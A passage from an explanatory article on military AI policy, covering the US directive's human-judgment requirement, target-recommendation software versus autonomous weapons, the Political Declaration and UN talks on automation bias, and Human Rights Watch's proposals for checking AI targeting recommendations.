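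The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Kahn describes this wording as a deliberate choice that covers the full range of systems and leaves people responsible for what a weapon does.

Software that recommends a target to an officer is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, because the officer selects the target. It therefore does not need the senior review, even if the officer approves its recommendations within seconds. A drone that picks its own targets among tanks in an empty desert would need the review, although it might well be less dangerous to civilians.

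The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, covers military AI in general, including decision aids. It isn't legally binding. One provision is that states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons are narrower, covering only weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Their provisional text of May 2025, which *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes, nonetheless calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Such measures would help with a person who supervises one of these weapons, but they would not cover most software that only recommends targets, even when people have little time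 to review the recommendations.

The laws of war apply to an attack whether or not a machine proposed it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions, an objection that is equally strong whether or not planners used AI.

Human Rights Watch also wants militaries not to base targeting decisions solely on AI recommendations. An officer could appear to comply just by signing each recommendation. A stricter rule would require the officer to check something specific, such as the date of the latest image of the target building.
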